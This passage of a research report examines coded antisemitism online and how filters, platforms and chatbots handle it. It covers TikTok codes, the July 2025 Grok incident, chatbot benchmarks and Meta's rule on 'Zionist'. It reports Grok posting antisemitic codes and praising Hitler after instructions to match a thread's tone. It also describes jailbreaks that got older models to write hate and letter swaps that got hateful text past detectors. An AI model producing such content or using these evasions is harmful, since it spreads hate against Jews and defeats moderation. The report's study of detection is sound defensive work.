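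HALTT has not yet been used to test filters. Franzese and colleagues suggest using it to check whether a filter wrongly flags literal uses of a term, such as a weather report about snowflakes. Every term in HALTT came from an existing list, so it can't alert an operator to new terms.

### Looking a word up when judging a post

Cui and colleagues built SeTox, a moderator that can search the web while it judges a post. The model picks out a term that may be new, searches for it, reads the results, then labels the post and explains its decision. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to do this with 1,595 examples.

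Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B caught 62.1% of the toxic sentences with neologisms. SeTox caught 92.9% and wrongly flagged about two of 134 harmless ones. A version trained without the search tool caught 87.6%, so most of the improvement came from the training. Searching helped more with terms the original model had not known, raising the share caught from 85.2% to 94.1%.

The search tool also had an advantage in this test because the researchers had added terms to their lexicon only if Google results showed a toxic meaning.

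Looking up a term avoids the wait for retraining, but it only works once somebody has explained the term online. In Operation Google, much of the press coverage came more than a week after the code appeared. A search before then might have found the 4chan thread, but most results for "Google" would have been about the company.

The model also has to detect when it should search. Language models give outdated answers as confidently as correct ones, according to *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026). A model may search for an unfamiliar word like "doomscrolling" but not for "Skype", because it can already define Skype.

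## Antisemitic emoji, numbers and memes on TikTok in 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 a local politician from the far-right German party AfD shared an Instagram video whose caption defended Adolf Hitler, calling him a painter from Austria instead of naming him and replacing the word "Jews" with a juice-box emoji. People use the same codes on TikTok, where one research team found about six times as many ambiguous posts as openly antisemitic ones in a sample of videos. TikTok users can also split a hateful meaning among a video's picture, sound, caption, hashtags and comments, so a filter that checks each part separately may miss it.

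### The painter and the juice box

TAG24's *AfD-Politikerin verbreitet "aus Tüdeligkeit" Nazi-Propaganda über Kinderblut und "Elite-Juden"* reproduces a caption in which a far-right influencer wrote that, according to the "propaganda" of a painter from Austria, "elite" juice boxes would drink our children's blood. She then asked whether viewers still thought the painter was the bad guy.

| Part of the caption | Ordinary meaning | Coded meaning |
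|---|---|---|
| A painter from Austria | Any Austrian artist | Hitler, who painted before he entered politics |
| Juice-box emoji | A drink | "Jews", which sounds like "juice" in English |
| Drinking children's blood | A horror story | The myth that Jews murder Christian children for rituals |

The painter and the juice box are harmless on their own, and the line about blood does not mention any protected group. Together they accuse Jews of murdering children, and the closing question invites viewers to side with Hitler.

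VOX-Pol's *Hate in Small Portions* (2026), an article by Wyn Brodersen and Maik Fielitz for a network of researchers on online extremism, describes three implicit references in the video. But TAG24 and taz's *AfD und Antisemitismus* reported that the video also showed an antisemitic caricature from the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. According to TAG24, the slogan "The Jews are our misfortune" appeared above it. A filter that compared images with known propaganda, or detected the text in them, could have caught the video without interpreting the caption.

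The politician said she had reposted about 20 videos on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and had not recognised this one as antisemitic. According to Brodersen and Fielitz, she also claimed not to know that Hitler painted or what the emoji meant. She deleted the video and apologised. Prosecutors opened an investigation for incitement to hatred. Saul pointed out that people can pass on a dog whistle without knowing it, but the slogan above the caricature is understandable without knowing any code.

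### What researchers found on TikTok

Brodersen and Fielitz used 34 hashtags to collect 20,965 TikTok posts from January 2025 to February 2026. They kept posts in German or English with more than 500 views, from accounts registered in Europe, North America, North Africa or the Middle East. They then labelled a weighted random sample of 2,446 posts by hand. About 3% of the sample were unambiguously antisemitic. Another 19% contained allusions, number codes or plays on sound that allowed an antisemitic reading without being explicit.

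The most common hashtag was #Agartha, the name of a mythical Aryan civilisation inside a hollow earth. Videos in this trend show Nazi flying saucers and AI-generated maps, usually as a joke. Some add the number 271, which stands for the false claim that only 271,000 Jews died in the Holocaust, when about six million did. The 271,000 figure comes from a historical document that counts death certificates from some of the concentration camps.

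A Bulgarian article, *"109", "271", емотиконка на кутия сок*, relays a report by the German broadcaster ARD on what appears to be the same research, but gives a total of 38,000 posts. It describes a TikTok video with almost 50,000 likes that challenged viewers to guess, "271 times", what "hanta" means in a certain language. The video appeared after an outbreak of hantavirus on a ship, when some people were blaming Jews for the disease and claiming that "hanta" means "fraud" in Hebrew. The virus is named after a river in South Korea. Viewers have to know both the rumour and the number to understand the video.

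In an earlier study, *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (VOX-Pol, 2025), Francesca Gentile and Isabella Gomez O'Keefe examined comments on one *Daily Mail* video about the gesture Elon Musk made during a speech at Donald Trump's inauguration. They chose the video because it had 70 million views and 131,000 comments by 26 January 2025. They sorted the comments they collected into praise for Musk, international responses, "us versus them" messages and far-right codes. The codes included a taco for Hispanic people and a watermelon for Black people, and some commenters taught others how to use them.

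Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe conclude that coded language lets extremists spread their ideas without moderation. They found such comments still up under one very popular video, but those comments can't show how many others TikTok had removed, or whether open hate would have lasted as long.

### Other codes

ADL's *Coded Hate* warns that extremists use harmless-looking phrases, symbols and numbers to promote hate on mainstream platforms. One example is a video that combines the phrase "Never Lose Your Smile" with the hashtag #austrianpainter. A filter that checked only the phrase would treat it as friendly advice. Because the ADL campaigns and goes to court against antisemitism, its examples are useful for identifying codes but not for estimating how common they are.

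News organisations have documented more codes. The table includes examples from *A teen’s guide to the antisemitic slang flourishing on social media* (2026), published by the Jewish news agency JTA, and from Belltower.News, a German site that reports on the far right.

| Code | Hidden meaning | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| "109 countries" | The false claim that 109 countries expelled Jews, who deserved it | JTA |
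| "Promised 3,000 years ago" | Mockery of the Jewish connection to Israel | JTA |
| Wooden-door emoji | Denial that the gas chambers at Auschwitz could have worked | Belltower.News |
| Glass-of-milk emoji | White supremacy | Belltower.News |

A code can be a whole joke rather than a single word or symbol. In one video that JTA describes, the creator asks whose fault it is if 109 bars ban the same person. The joke doesn't mention Jews or countries, so a blocklist containing "109 countries" would miss it. Adding "109" by itself would also flag prices, bus routes and sports results.

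### Why video is harder than text

A platform can check a video's parts separately by turning speech into text, reading the words on the screen, comparing the sound with known recordings and running an image classifier on selected frames. Suppose a video's caption scores 0.3 for hate, its picture 0.2 and its sound 0.1. A system that removes a video only if one part scores above 0.8 would let this one pass, even if the combination is plainly hateful. A model that receives all the parts together could do better, but it would still have to recognize the codes.

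Brodersen and Fielitz report that automated moderation and keyword-based research both tend to miss meanings spread across a video in this way. In *Memefication of antisemitism*, Salhi and Goldhorn (2025) also describe how people hide antisemitism on TikTok by combining several forms of expression.

A video's soundtrack can contain a message that is absent from its text. Belltower.News' *Trend Nationalsozialismus* found a TikTok video about Hitler in the First World War, labelled as history. Its soundtrack combined sad music with part of a speech in which Hitler attacked a "rootless" international clique, by which he meant Jews. TikTok users can reuse a sound in their own videos, so removing one recording can affect many posts at once, and could also affect history teachers who use it in a lesson.

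The meaning of a comment may depend on the video it appears under. In Belltower.News' *shift & tell Videoreihe*, Rosa Jellinek described how people posted GIFs of flamethrowers under her videos about Jewish holidays. A word filter can't catch such a comment because it contains no text, and the same GIF might be harmless under a clip from an action film. A moderator has to see the GIF and the video together to recognise the threat.

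### Jokes, membership and reach

Codes also help people recognise each other and have fun. Brodersen and Fielitz argue that irony drives the Agartha trend rather than disguising its ideology. Users enjoy inventing increasingly absurd versions that outsiders won't understand. This would explain why a code can survive after critics expose it, as the triple parentheses did. A user who shares a joke about 271 may care more about making friends laugh than deceiving a moderator.

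TikTok can spread those jokes far beyond the group because its recommendation system relies more on what people watch than on whom they know. A post that uses a popular sound or meme can reach viewers who would never follow an extremist account. Brodersen told ARD that ironic and provocative posts do well because they draw more reactions, and that ambiguity makes people curious and keeps them watching.

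Some of those viewers spread the message without understanding it. JTA interviewed a high school student in Chicago who liked an Instagram post that called someone "spiritually Israeli", a phrase for something hollow or inauthentic. He had seen the phrase in many videos and thought it was an ordinary meme until a Jewish friend explained that it was an insult to Israeli and Jewish culture. His like may have helped the post reach others.

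Ambiguous posts reached more people than explicit ones in Brodersen and Fielitz's sample. A quarter of the explicit posts had more than about 16,500 views, while a quarter of the ambiguous ones had more than 27,000. Ambiguous posts may have followed more popular trends, or TikTok may have limited the reach of explicit ones, so the ambiguity itself may not explain the difference. Belltower.News reported in 2021 that TikTok often limited the reach of openly far-right profiles.

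### Whether people use codes to evade filters

Researchers usually infer a poster's intentions from the post, but the best evidence of evasion would be users switching to a code after a platform blocks the open term. Belltower.News found something close to this in 2026. The hashtag "Hitler" led mostly to educational videos, which suggested that TikTok moderated it, while about 10,000 posts used "The Painter", a code for Hitler. Many had captions saying that the painter was right. But the posts could also have come from people copying a popular joke, and the article does not establish which users had changed their wording or why.

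The campaign group StopAntisemitism reported accounts to TikTok from July 2025 to July 2026 and says enforcement improved after the company created a policy position for hate speech. Over the same year, the group says, more users adopted altered spellings, euphemisms and coded references to avoid moderation, according to JNS's *Report finds TikTok has best response to Jew-hatred, then Instagram, X*. The group chose which accounts to report, so its observations may not apply to TikTok as a whole.

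Some users may be trying to avoid the law rather than a filter. People who post swastikas in Germany risk prosecution, and Belltower.News explains that the far right therefore uses a red cross emoji instead. Readers can't tell from such a post alone whether its author was worried about a filter, a prosecutor or a teacher.

It is also unclear how much codes protect a post once somebody reports it. *Tech-giganternes manglende moderation af antisemitisk indhold* (2026), by AKVAH, an organisation that records antisemitic incidents in Denmark, found that Meta and TikTok removed less than half of the antisemitic content AKVAH reported. Removals followed no consistent pattern, and both companies left up some direct threats as well as some memes and emoji. However, these were posts AKVAH had already found and reported, so codes could still help a post avoid automatic detection or keep users from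 reporting it.

### When commenters recognise a code

Commenters can expose a code by explaining it, but whether they do depends on what they know. In *Beyond Algorithmic Detection*, Agarwal and Falade (2026) studied this in Reddit discussions about climate change. From 721,236 discussions, they selected 13,780 posts that scored at least 0.60 on a measure of evasion. They use "moderates" in their title in the statistical sense, meaning that a reader's expertise changes how well coded language works, and they did not study commenters removing posts.

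The study found that noticing a label is a euphemism helped audiences generally, while judging whether someone is misusing scientific terms helped only experts and went with a 16.5% reduction in harm. It therefore recommends teaching users about euphemisms and asking specialists to handle misused jargon. A language model's harm ratings agreed fairly well with those of experts (kappa = 0.73).

If the distinction also applies to antisemitic codes, a short explanation may be enough for "the painter", but a reader who sees 271,000 presented as an official death toll needs to know what the document counted. The study doesn't test this and contains no data from TikTok.

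Explaining an antisemitic code in public can attract abuse. After the Anne Frank Educational Centre in Frankfurt posted a TikTok video about "goyslop", it received a flood of antisemitic and sexist abuse, much of it aimed at the young presenter, according to WNOZ's *Antisemitischer Hass gegen Bildungsstätte nach TikTok-Video*. "Goyslop" combines "goy" with "slop" and implies that Jews deliberately make other people ill with bad food. Fitness and nutrition influencers with large audiences drew more attention to the video by responding to it. The centre's director said that even her staff had not experienced abuse of this scale and severity before.

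### TikTok's rule and its response

TikTok's guidelines prohibit content that promotes "hate or attacks based on protected attributes like race or religion", according to JTA's *TikTok has taken steps to combat antisemitism* (2026). As worded, the rule covers attacks in emoji as well as in words, but it is hard to prove what an ambiguous post means. Tal-Or Montemayor, who runs CyberWell, a company that helps platforms enforce their rules on antisemitism, told JTA that no platform would act against coded language at scale without more context. Meta has tried to settle one such case in advance with a written rule on the word "Zionist".

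TikTok hired a hate speech specialist in 2025 to work on antisemitism and has removed some antisemitic sounds. But its search tool still suggested antisemitic phrases when a student journalist tested it for JTA. When she typed "Jews", the top suggestion was a misspelled version of the claim that Jews rule the world, and it led to accounts that promoted this stereotype. TikTok bases suggestions on what other users search for, so a code can spread through the search bar even if posts that use it are hard to find.

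TikTok claims to have removed 98% of the content that violated its guidelines, according to JTA. StopAntisemitism reported 324 posts and found that TikTok acted on only 156 of them (48%). These figures do not directly contradict each other, because TikTok can count only the violations it has recognised, while StopAntisemitism counted posts that it considered violations. If TikTok judged a reported coded post harmless, that post would lower StopAntisemitism's figure but not TikTok's.

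### What outsiders cannot measure

Nobody outside TikTok can say how common coded antisemitism is on the platform. Brodersen and Fielitz state that their sample is not representative, because it includes only posts tagged with one of the chosen hashtags. The Forward similarly criticized an earlier study that reported a 912% rise in antisemitism on TikTok. That study found 415 antisemitic comments, very few for a platform with trillions of videos, and used a definition that can be read to include criticism of Israel.

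The data also leave out deleted posts. Brodersen and Fielitz found about 3 explicit posts for every 19 ambiguous ones. A filter that works well against open hate but badly against codes could produce that ratio, for example if users uploaded equal numbers of both and TikTok removed 85% of the explicit posts but only 5% of the ambiguous ones. The same ratio could also arise with no working filter, if TikTok removed nothing and users preferred ambiguous posts.

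To tell these cases apart, researchers would need a random sample of everything users uploaded, including deleted posts, with the time and reason for each removal. They would also need to know which posts TikTok had hidden from recommendations and which harmless ones it had removed by mistake. Even with this data, they could not tell how many viewers understood a code. Someone who watches a video about 271 may be a committed antisemite, a person who reports it, or a teenager who wonders what the number means.

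## How Grok came to write coded antisemitism in July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, answered users with antisemitic codes and open praise of Adolf Hitler. xAI blamed outdated instructions to match the tone of the posts Grok answered. Outsiders could only partly check this explanation. In later tests, chatbots varied widely in how well they countered antisemitic ideas, and some models still wrote hateful text on request.

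### What Grok posted

X users can get a public reply from the chatbot Grok by typing "@grok" in a post. On 8 July one user asked about a woman in a screenshot. Grok identified her as Cindy Steinberg and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the recent Texas floods. It added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say", according to CBS News.

Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) explained that a troll account with that name had called children who died at a Christian summer camp "future fascists". The woman in the screenshot probably had nothing to do with the account. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced what appears to be the same video to a TikTok post from 2021.

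Gizmodo, quoted by Gruber (2025), explained that Nazis on X reply "every damn time" to a person's surname to blame Jews for something bad. WIRED's *Grok Is Spewing Antisemitic Garbage on X* (2025) noted that neo-Nazis have used the phrase to harass Jews online. When users asked Grok what it meant by the phrase, it spelled out the hidden meaning instead of denying it. It called the remark a nod to the "pattern-noticing meme" and wrote that people with surnames like Steinberg, "often Jewish", kept turning up in far-left activism. "Noticing" is also code, which Blue Square Alliance, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, says refers to people supposedly beginning to notice a Jewish conspiracy for global control.

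In another exchange, a user asked whether any individuals control the government. Grok replied, without mentioning Jews, that one group was overrepresented "way beyond their 2% population share" in Hollywood, on Wall Street and in Joe Biden's cabinet. *Musk says AI chatbot Grok's antisemitic messages are being addressed* (Zahn, 2025) notes that Jews make up roughly 2% of the US population.

Other posts were openly antisemitic. When asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to "deal with this problem", Grok named Hitler and wrote that he would "spot the pattern and handle it decisively". In another reply, it described rounding people up, stripping them of their rights and using camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*.

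In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), members of Congress wrote that Grok had repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. They did not name the trope, but it may have been "every damn time". Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) cites an immigration policy specialist who said Grok had used that phrase hundreds of times.

### xAI's explanation

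xAI published an apology and a technical explanation on 12 July. According to xAI, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July added a set of old instructions to those Grok normally received. The company switched Grok off on X at about 3:13 p.m. the next day, roughly 16 hours later.

A chatbot typically receives its standing instructions, called the system prompt, along with the conversation. Adding a sentence to those instructions can therefore change the chatbot's replies immediately, without retraining.

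The added text had eleven points, including a ban on links and a rule to reply in the language of the post. To find the cause, xAI's staff ran ablations, tests in which they remove parts of a system to see whether its behaviour changes. They blamed three instructions:

- Grok should tell it like it is and not fear offending "people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
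- It should reply "just like a human" and keep the response engaging.

xAI wrote that these instructions together led Grok to prioritize matching earlier posts in the thread over responding responsibly or refusing. In a thread of antisemitic jokes, another antisemitic joke would match the tone. Grok's reply then became part of the thread, adding one more hostile post for Grok to match in its next reply.

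xAI deleted the added instructions and tested Grok on simulations of the threads that had caused trouble. It also added monitoring and checks before release, and promised to publish the new system prompt. It turned the account back on as it issued the apology, according to Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*.

These changes could not remove the "MechaHitler" meme that Grok's posts had left on the web. xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July. When users asked for its surname, it searched the internet, found the meme and repeated the name. Willison (2025) reported that xAI then added an instruction to base answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of earlier versions of Grok.

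### What outsiders could check

NPR reported that Grok appeared to stop giving text answers on the afternoon of 8 July. Screenshots preserved many of the deleted posts, but outsiders could not check the added instructions in the same way. After an earlier incident, xAI had promised in May to publish Grok's system prompts. But the software developer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that the sentence about offending politically correct people was missing from the history of published prompts. This fits xAI's claim that separate code added the sentence, and it means that the published prompts did not show everything Grok received.

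Over the weekend of 5 and 6 July, xAI had changed the public prompt to tell Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. xAI removed the first instruction on 8 July, but its later explanation did not mention either one.

Many reporters suspected this change, and there is evidence that such instructions affected Grok's answers. Before the change, Grok said that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly since 2016. When the *New York Times* tested it afterwards, Grok associated the left with more violent incidents, according to The Decoder. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the newspaper's questions. Those tests measured political slant, so they can't show how much the public prompt contributed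 to the antisemitic posts.

Some of Grok's behaviour is also hard to explain by the 16-hour update. On 5 July, two days before the update, Grok wrote that Jewish people "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios, Axios reported. In May it had expressed doubt that six million Jews died in the Holocaust. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) added that some of the replies on 8 July contained unprompted Nazi references.

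xAI maintained that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. But none of the eleven points mentioned Jews or surnames, so the model must have picked up the meme from its training data or from posts it read on X. The instructions may have made it much more likely to use something it already knew.

### Why the coded posts are harder to filter

On 8 July xAI announced that it had taken action to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which suggests a filter on Grok's output. The company has not made its filters public, so outsiders can only infer from how other filters work which posts would have been hard to catch.

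| Grok's words | What a filter would need to know |
|---|---|
| "Adolf Hitler, no question" | Who Hitler was, and that the question asked for a solution |
| "that surname? Every damn time" | Which surname, that it is often Jewish, and how neo-Nazis use the phrase |
| "2% population share" | Which group makes up about 2% of Americans, and the conspiracy theory about it |

A keyword filter could catch the first reply by looking for "Hitler", but it would also block Grok's later statement condemning him. A classifier could probably tell the two apart by the surrounding words. "Every damn time" is much less informative, because people also write it about everyday annoyances such as printer jams. A filter that checks only Grok's latest reply may also miss the surname if it appears earlier in the thread.

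Adding the phrase to a blocklist would have stopped many of the posts, but not the one about 2%. A filter could catch that one by looking for mentions of a small unnamed group alongside Hollywood, Wall Street and the government, but it might also flag articles that explain the conspiracy theory.

A second language model could explain each draft reply before publication, and the filter could judge the explanation instead of the reply. Grok's own answers suggest this approach, since it could explain the phrase "every damn time" to users who asked. GPT-3 gave many more hidden meanings when Mendelsohn and colleagues asked for them directly. The second model would need its own instructions, because those that misled Grok could mislead it too. It would also add to running costs and might read hidden meanings into harmless remarks about surnames.

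A chatbot posts everything it writes from one account, so a filter can also look for sudden repetition, which is rare in a human user's account. If the chatbot's account suddenly uses the same phrase 100 times in an hour, software can alert staff even if nobody knows yet what the phrase means.

### The ADL's comparison of six chatbots

During the incident, the ADL announced that in brief initial testing, Grok had reproduced terms that antisemites and extremists often use. The ADL ran a larger comparison from August to October 2025 and published the results in January 2026 as *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism*. The report covers more than 25,000 chats about three kinds of content: classic anti-Jewish tropes, antisemitism aimed at Zionists or Zionism, and extremist narratives.

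The researchers used survey questions, open-ended prompts, conversations with several steps, requests to summarise documents, and images to interpret. People and AI models then assessed how well each chatbot detected and countered the harmful idea. Particle.news' *ADL Index Ranks Claude Best at Countering Antisemitism* gives the overall scores out of 100:

| Chatbot | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude | 80 |
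| ChatGPT | 57 |
| DeepSeek | 50 |
| Gemini | 49 |
| Llama | 31 |
| Grok | 21 |

Grok detected bias at high rates in survey questions but scored zero on five other tests, according to Ground News' *ADL finds Grok is the worst AI chatbot at countering antisemitism*. On average, the chatbots did best on survey questions and worst on summaries. Some summaries repeated, without warning or counterargument, arguments that Jews control the financial system.

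A chatbot can judge a claim when answering a survey question, but a request for a summary only requires it to restate the claim. A historian might want an accurate summary of a propaganda leaflet without a rebuttal after every point. The ADL's scoring counts the missing rebuttal as a failure because other users could mistake the summary for a fair account.

The examples in the ADL's announcement are mostly openly antisemitic claims, such as a video script about "Jewish-controlled central banks". Rejecting a familiar conspiracy theory is easier for a chatbot than recognising a coded phrase like "every damn time". The ADL also designed the test around ordinary users rather than bad actors, whereas neo-Nazi accounts had goaded Grok in July.

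### How the scorer's definition affects the ranking

The main objection to such tests is that the scorer decides what counts as antisemitism. People disagree about when criticism of Zionism becomes antisemitic, and platforms face the same dispute when they write rules about the word "Zionist". A chatbot that presents arguments on both sides could lose points under one definition but not another.

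Suppose an index averages three equally weighted categories, with these invented scores:

| | Anti-Jewish | Anti-Zionist | Extremist | Average of all three | Average without anti-Zionist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 90 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 75 |
| Chatbot B | 70 | 65 | 60 | 65 | 65 |

Counting the disputed category changes the top-ranked chatbot from Chatbot A to Chatbot B. The ADL partly answers the objection by using separate categories, so readers who reject its view of anti-Zionism can look at the anti-Jewish results alone. But they still have to accept the ADL's judgment of what makes a good answer to an antisemitic claim.

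### Newer models in HateBench

HateBench (Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests how well detectors catch hate speech written by language models. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the work with six of the original models and three others. They used three negative prompts and three positive or neutral ones about each of 34 groups. They sent each prompt three times on its own and three times inside each of two jailbreaks, texts meant to make a model ignore its safety training, and collected 1,836 responses per model.

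| Model | Hateful responses, original study | Hateful responses, re-run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 |
| GPT-4 | 312 | 0 |
| Vicuna | 703 | 874 |
| Baichuan2 | 677 | 873 |
| Dolly2 | 551 | 857 |
| OPT | 310 | 742 |
| GPT-5-nano | – | 0 |
| GPT-OSS | – | 0 |
| Mistral-Instruct | – | 1,253 |

Becker and colleagues conclude that newer models have safeguards against such requests. The table supports this only for OpenAI, which made all three models that wrote no hate. Mistral-Instruct, another of the added models, wrote the most hate. Two old jailbreaks are also a weak test, since developers may have trained their models to resist those particular texts.

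Some of the increases probably come from the change in scoring. People labelled the original responses, but GPT-5-mini labelled nearly all of those in the re-run. It agreed with human labels on 87.6% of a sample of 900, and in most of its errors it labelled harmless text as hateful. It disagreed with people most often on OPT's responses, 36% of the time. OPT's count more than doubled even though the re-run used the same version of the model.

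Another reason to doubt Mistral-Instruct's total is that only 918 of its responses were to negative prompts, so GPT-5-mini must have labelled at least 335 responses to positive or neutral prompts as hateful. The jailbreaks may have made Mistral-Instruct abusive even when the prompt didn't ask for hate, or GPT-5-mini may have mislabelled swearing as hate.

### How well detectors catch what the models write

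To see how detectors handle different authors, Becker and colleagues ran them on the original study's texts and on comments written by people. These are the F1 scores for three of the nine detectors:

| Detector | GPT-3.5's texts | GPT-4's texts | Human-written comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.933 | 0.613 | 0.484 |
| OpenAI's newer moderation service | 0.941 | 0.658 | 0.520 |
| TweetHate | 0.909 | 0.746 | 0.663 |

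Perspective scored much lower on GPT-4's texts than on GPT-3.5's, and about half of that gap arises because only 30% of GPT-4's texts were hateful, compared with 72% of GPT-3.5's. If Perspective had made errors at its overall rates on both sets, it would have scored about 0.73 on GPT-4's texts and 0.89 on GPT-3.5's.

OpenAI's newer service scored best on the re-run's own texts. Becker and colleagues suspect that this is partly because an OpenAI model also labeled those texts. A detector has an advantage if it classifies hate the way the scorer does, just as a chatbot has an advantage if it applies the ADL's definition.

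With thresholds that maximised F1, most detectors flagged many harmless texts about gay people, including one that began "Gay people are awesome". The problem disappeared with the original study's thresholds.

Detectors remained easy to evade. A program that changed only individual letters got about two-thirds of a fresh sample of 120 hateful texts past OpenAI's newer service. In a small manual check, about 80% of such altered texts were still as hateful as the originals.

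Like ToxiGen, HateBench starts from requests that name a group, so it reveals little about replies that hide their target. Becker and colleagues point to SoftHateBench, a 2026 benchmark, as a closer test. It contains hostile arguments written to comply with a platform's rules, and many systems that detect explicit hate miss them.

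## Meta's 2024 rule on “Zionist” and other written policies for coded words

On 9 July 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, published a rule on when attacks on "Zionists" count as attacks on Jews or Israelis. The rule lists kinds of attack that moderators should remove, but allows the word itself and criticism of Zionism as a political movement. Meta has since rewritten its hate speech policy and now relies mainly on user reports to decide which hateful posts to remove. Language models can apply such policies to posts, but in one experiment adding the same sentence improved one model's decisions and worsened another's.

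### What the rule prohibits

Zionism is the political movement that led to the founding of Israel and supports it today. Meta's policy protects people from attacks based on religion or nationality but not political beliefs, so a user may call a political movement's supporters stupid, but not a religion's followers. People use "Zionist" both for supporters of the movement and for Jews or Israelis in general.

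According to Meta's *Update from the Policy Forum on our approach to ‘Zionist’* (2024), the company had long treated the word as a proxy, or stand-in, for Jews or Israelis in two cases. One was a comparison of Zionists to rats, a familiar antisemitic image. The other was a post whose context made the meaning clear, such as one that mentions Jews celebrating Passover and then expresses hatred of "those Zionists". The 2024 rule kept both cases and added five kinds of attack:

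- claims that Zionists run the world or control the media
- dehumanizing comparisons, such as to pigs, filth or vermin
- calls for physical harm
- denials of existence
- mockery of people for having a disease

These attacks break the rule when the post is not explicitly about the political movement. The table applies the rule to three invented posts.

| Post | Likely decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
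| "Zionists decide what the newspapers print." | Remove | It claims that Zionists control the media and does not mention the movement |
| "Zionists are wrong about the settlements." | Leave up | It disagrees with a political position |
| "I can't stand Zionists." | Depends on context | Alone, it may be about politics, but under a photo of a family at a synagogue it probably means Jews |

Under the rule, moderators use the accusation as evidence of what "Zionist" means. Antisemites claimed that Jews controlled the press long before Israel existed, so a moderator can recognize the claim without knowing the author's intentions. "Zionist lobbyists got this editorial withdrawn" is harder to judge because it describes political activity and also alleges influence over a newspaper, and the rule does not specify which should count for more.

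### Supporters, critics and missing evidence

The World Jewish Congress welcomed the rule as "a much-needed advancement" against online antisemitism, as Israel Hayom (2024) reported. A platform that removes "Jews control the media" achieves little if the user can repost the sentence with "Zionists" in place of "Jews". Many of the 145 experts and organizations Meta consulted regarded "Zionist" as a proxy, especially next to old conspiracy theories about Jewish power. Many others told Meta that people mostly use the word for the Israeli government and its supporters.

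Critics feared that moderators would remove political speech. Access Now, a digital rights organization, had argued before the change that Meta must distinguish attacks on ideas from incitement against people. Two days after the announcement, 7amleh (2024), a Palestinian digital rights group, published a joint statement with Jewish Voice for Peace and other organizations. The groups pointed out that many Jews oppose Zionism and many Zionists are not Jewish. They conceded that the rule did not completely equate Zionism with Judaism, but considered it "dangerously close" to doing so.

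Their concern has some support from a Facebook moderator, who told The Intercept (2021) that the policy then in force left "very little wiggle room for criticism of Zionism". This is one anonymous account of an older policy, but it suggests that moderators may apply an exception for political speech more narrowly than the company intended.

Public data are not enough to tell whether the 2024 rule had the effects that either side predicted. The Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, had asked Meta to track how much hate on its platforms targets each protected group. Meta declined, citing limited resources, according to the Board's June 2026 decision, *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil*. By then, Meta had also not yet given the Board the data it had promised on the accuracy of its moderation. Outsiders would need such figures and a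 sample of removed posts to estimate how much antisemitism the rule caught and how much political criticism it removed by mistake.

### When a nationality stands for a government

In September 2024 the Oversight Board ruled that the pro-Palestinian slogan "From the river to the sea" does not by itself violate Meta's policy. Axios' *Meta oversight board rules pro-Palestinian phrase not hate speech violation* (2024) explained that a post with the slogan can still break the rules if it also contains hateful language. In a passage quoted by CTech's *Meta's content moderation under fire for allowing "River to the Sea" posts*, the Board also objected to using the slogan to trigger review, reasoning that this would hinder political speech because the phrase has several meanings. Many filters work this way, searching for a suspicious phrase and then examining the posts that contain it.

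Meta had left another question about "Zionist" open in July. Its policy prohibited calling a nationality criminals, but "Zionists are war criminals" may be a comment on a government or an army. Meta asked the Board for guidance and referred three posts about other groups. In the Oversight Board's *Criminal Allegations Based on Nationality* (2024), the Board reached these decisions:

| What the post claimed | Board's decision | Main reason |
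|---|---|---|
| Russians and Americans are criminals, but Americans are more honorable because they admit it | Restore | The comparison is probably between two states |
| All Israelis are criminals | Keep removed | "All" targets people, and nothing in the post refers to state actions |
| All Indians are rapists | Keep removed | "All" targets people, and nothing in the post refers to government policy |

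A minority of the Board thought that removing the last two posts was disproportionate.

The Board recommended allowing such accusations when the people accused, such as soldiers or police, or the crime, such as an atrocity, suggest that the user means a state. It also proposed that words such as "all" or "the", as in "the Americans commit crimes", could indicate an attack on a whole people. Two months earlier, Meta had used "the Americans" as an example of shorthand for the American government. Moderators who followed both documents could therefore take "the" as evidence of either meaning. The Board also noted that such grammatical clues vary between languages.

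In November 2024, Meta promised to explore the recommendation (*Criminal Allegations Based on Nationality*, 2024), but its current policy does not contain the proposed exception.

### The January 2025 rewrite

On 7 January 2025 Meta renamed its hate speech policy "hateful conduct" and loosened it. For example, the new text allows people to call others mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation (Schneider, 2025, *Meta removes many hate speech protections*). Meta's current policy, *Hateful conduct*, does not mention "Zionist". It still states that Meta treats certain words as proxies for protected groups, but does not identify those words. The table compares the 2024 list with what the current policy prohibits when the target is a protected group.

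| Attack in the 2024 rule on "Zionist" | Current general policy |
|---|---|
| Control of the world or the media | Prohibits claims that Jews control financial, political or media institutions |
| Comparisons to pigs, filth or vermin | Prohibits comparisons to animals. A separate entry for filth is gone, but insults about dirtiness remain prohibited |
| Calls for physical harm | Prohibits them here or under a separate policy on violence |
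| Denials of existence | No longer has a specific line on them |
| Mockery for having a disease | Prohibits it |

Even without that line, some of these denials, such as a post that says a group should not exist, may break another part of Meta's policy.

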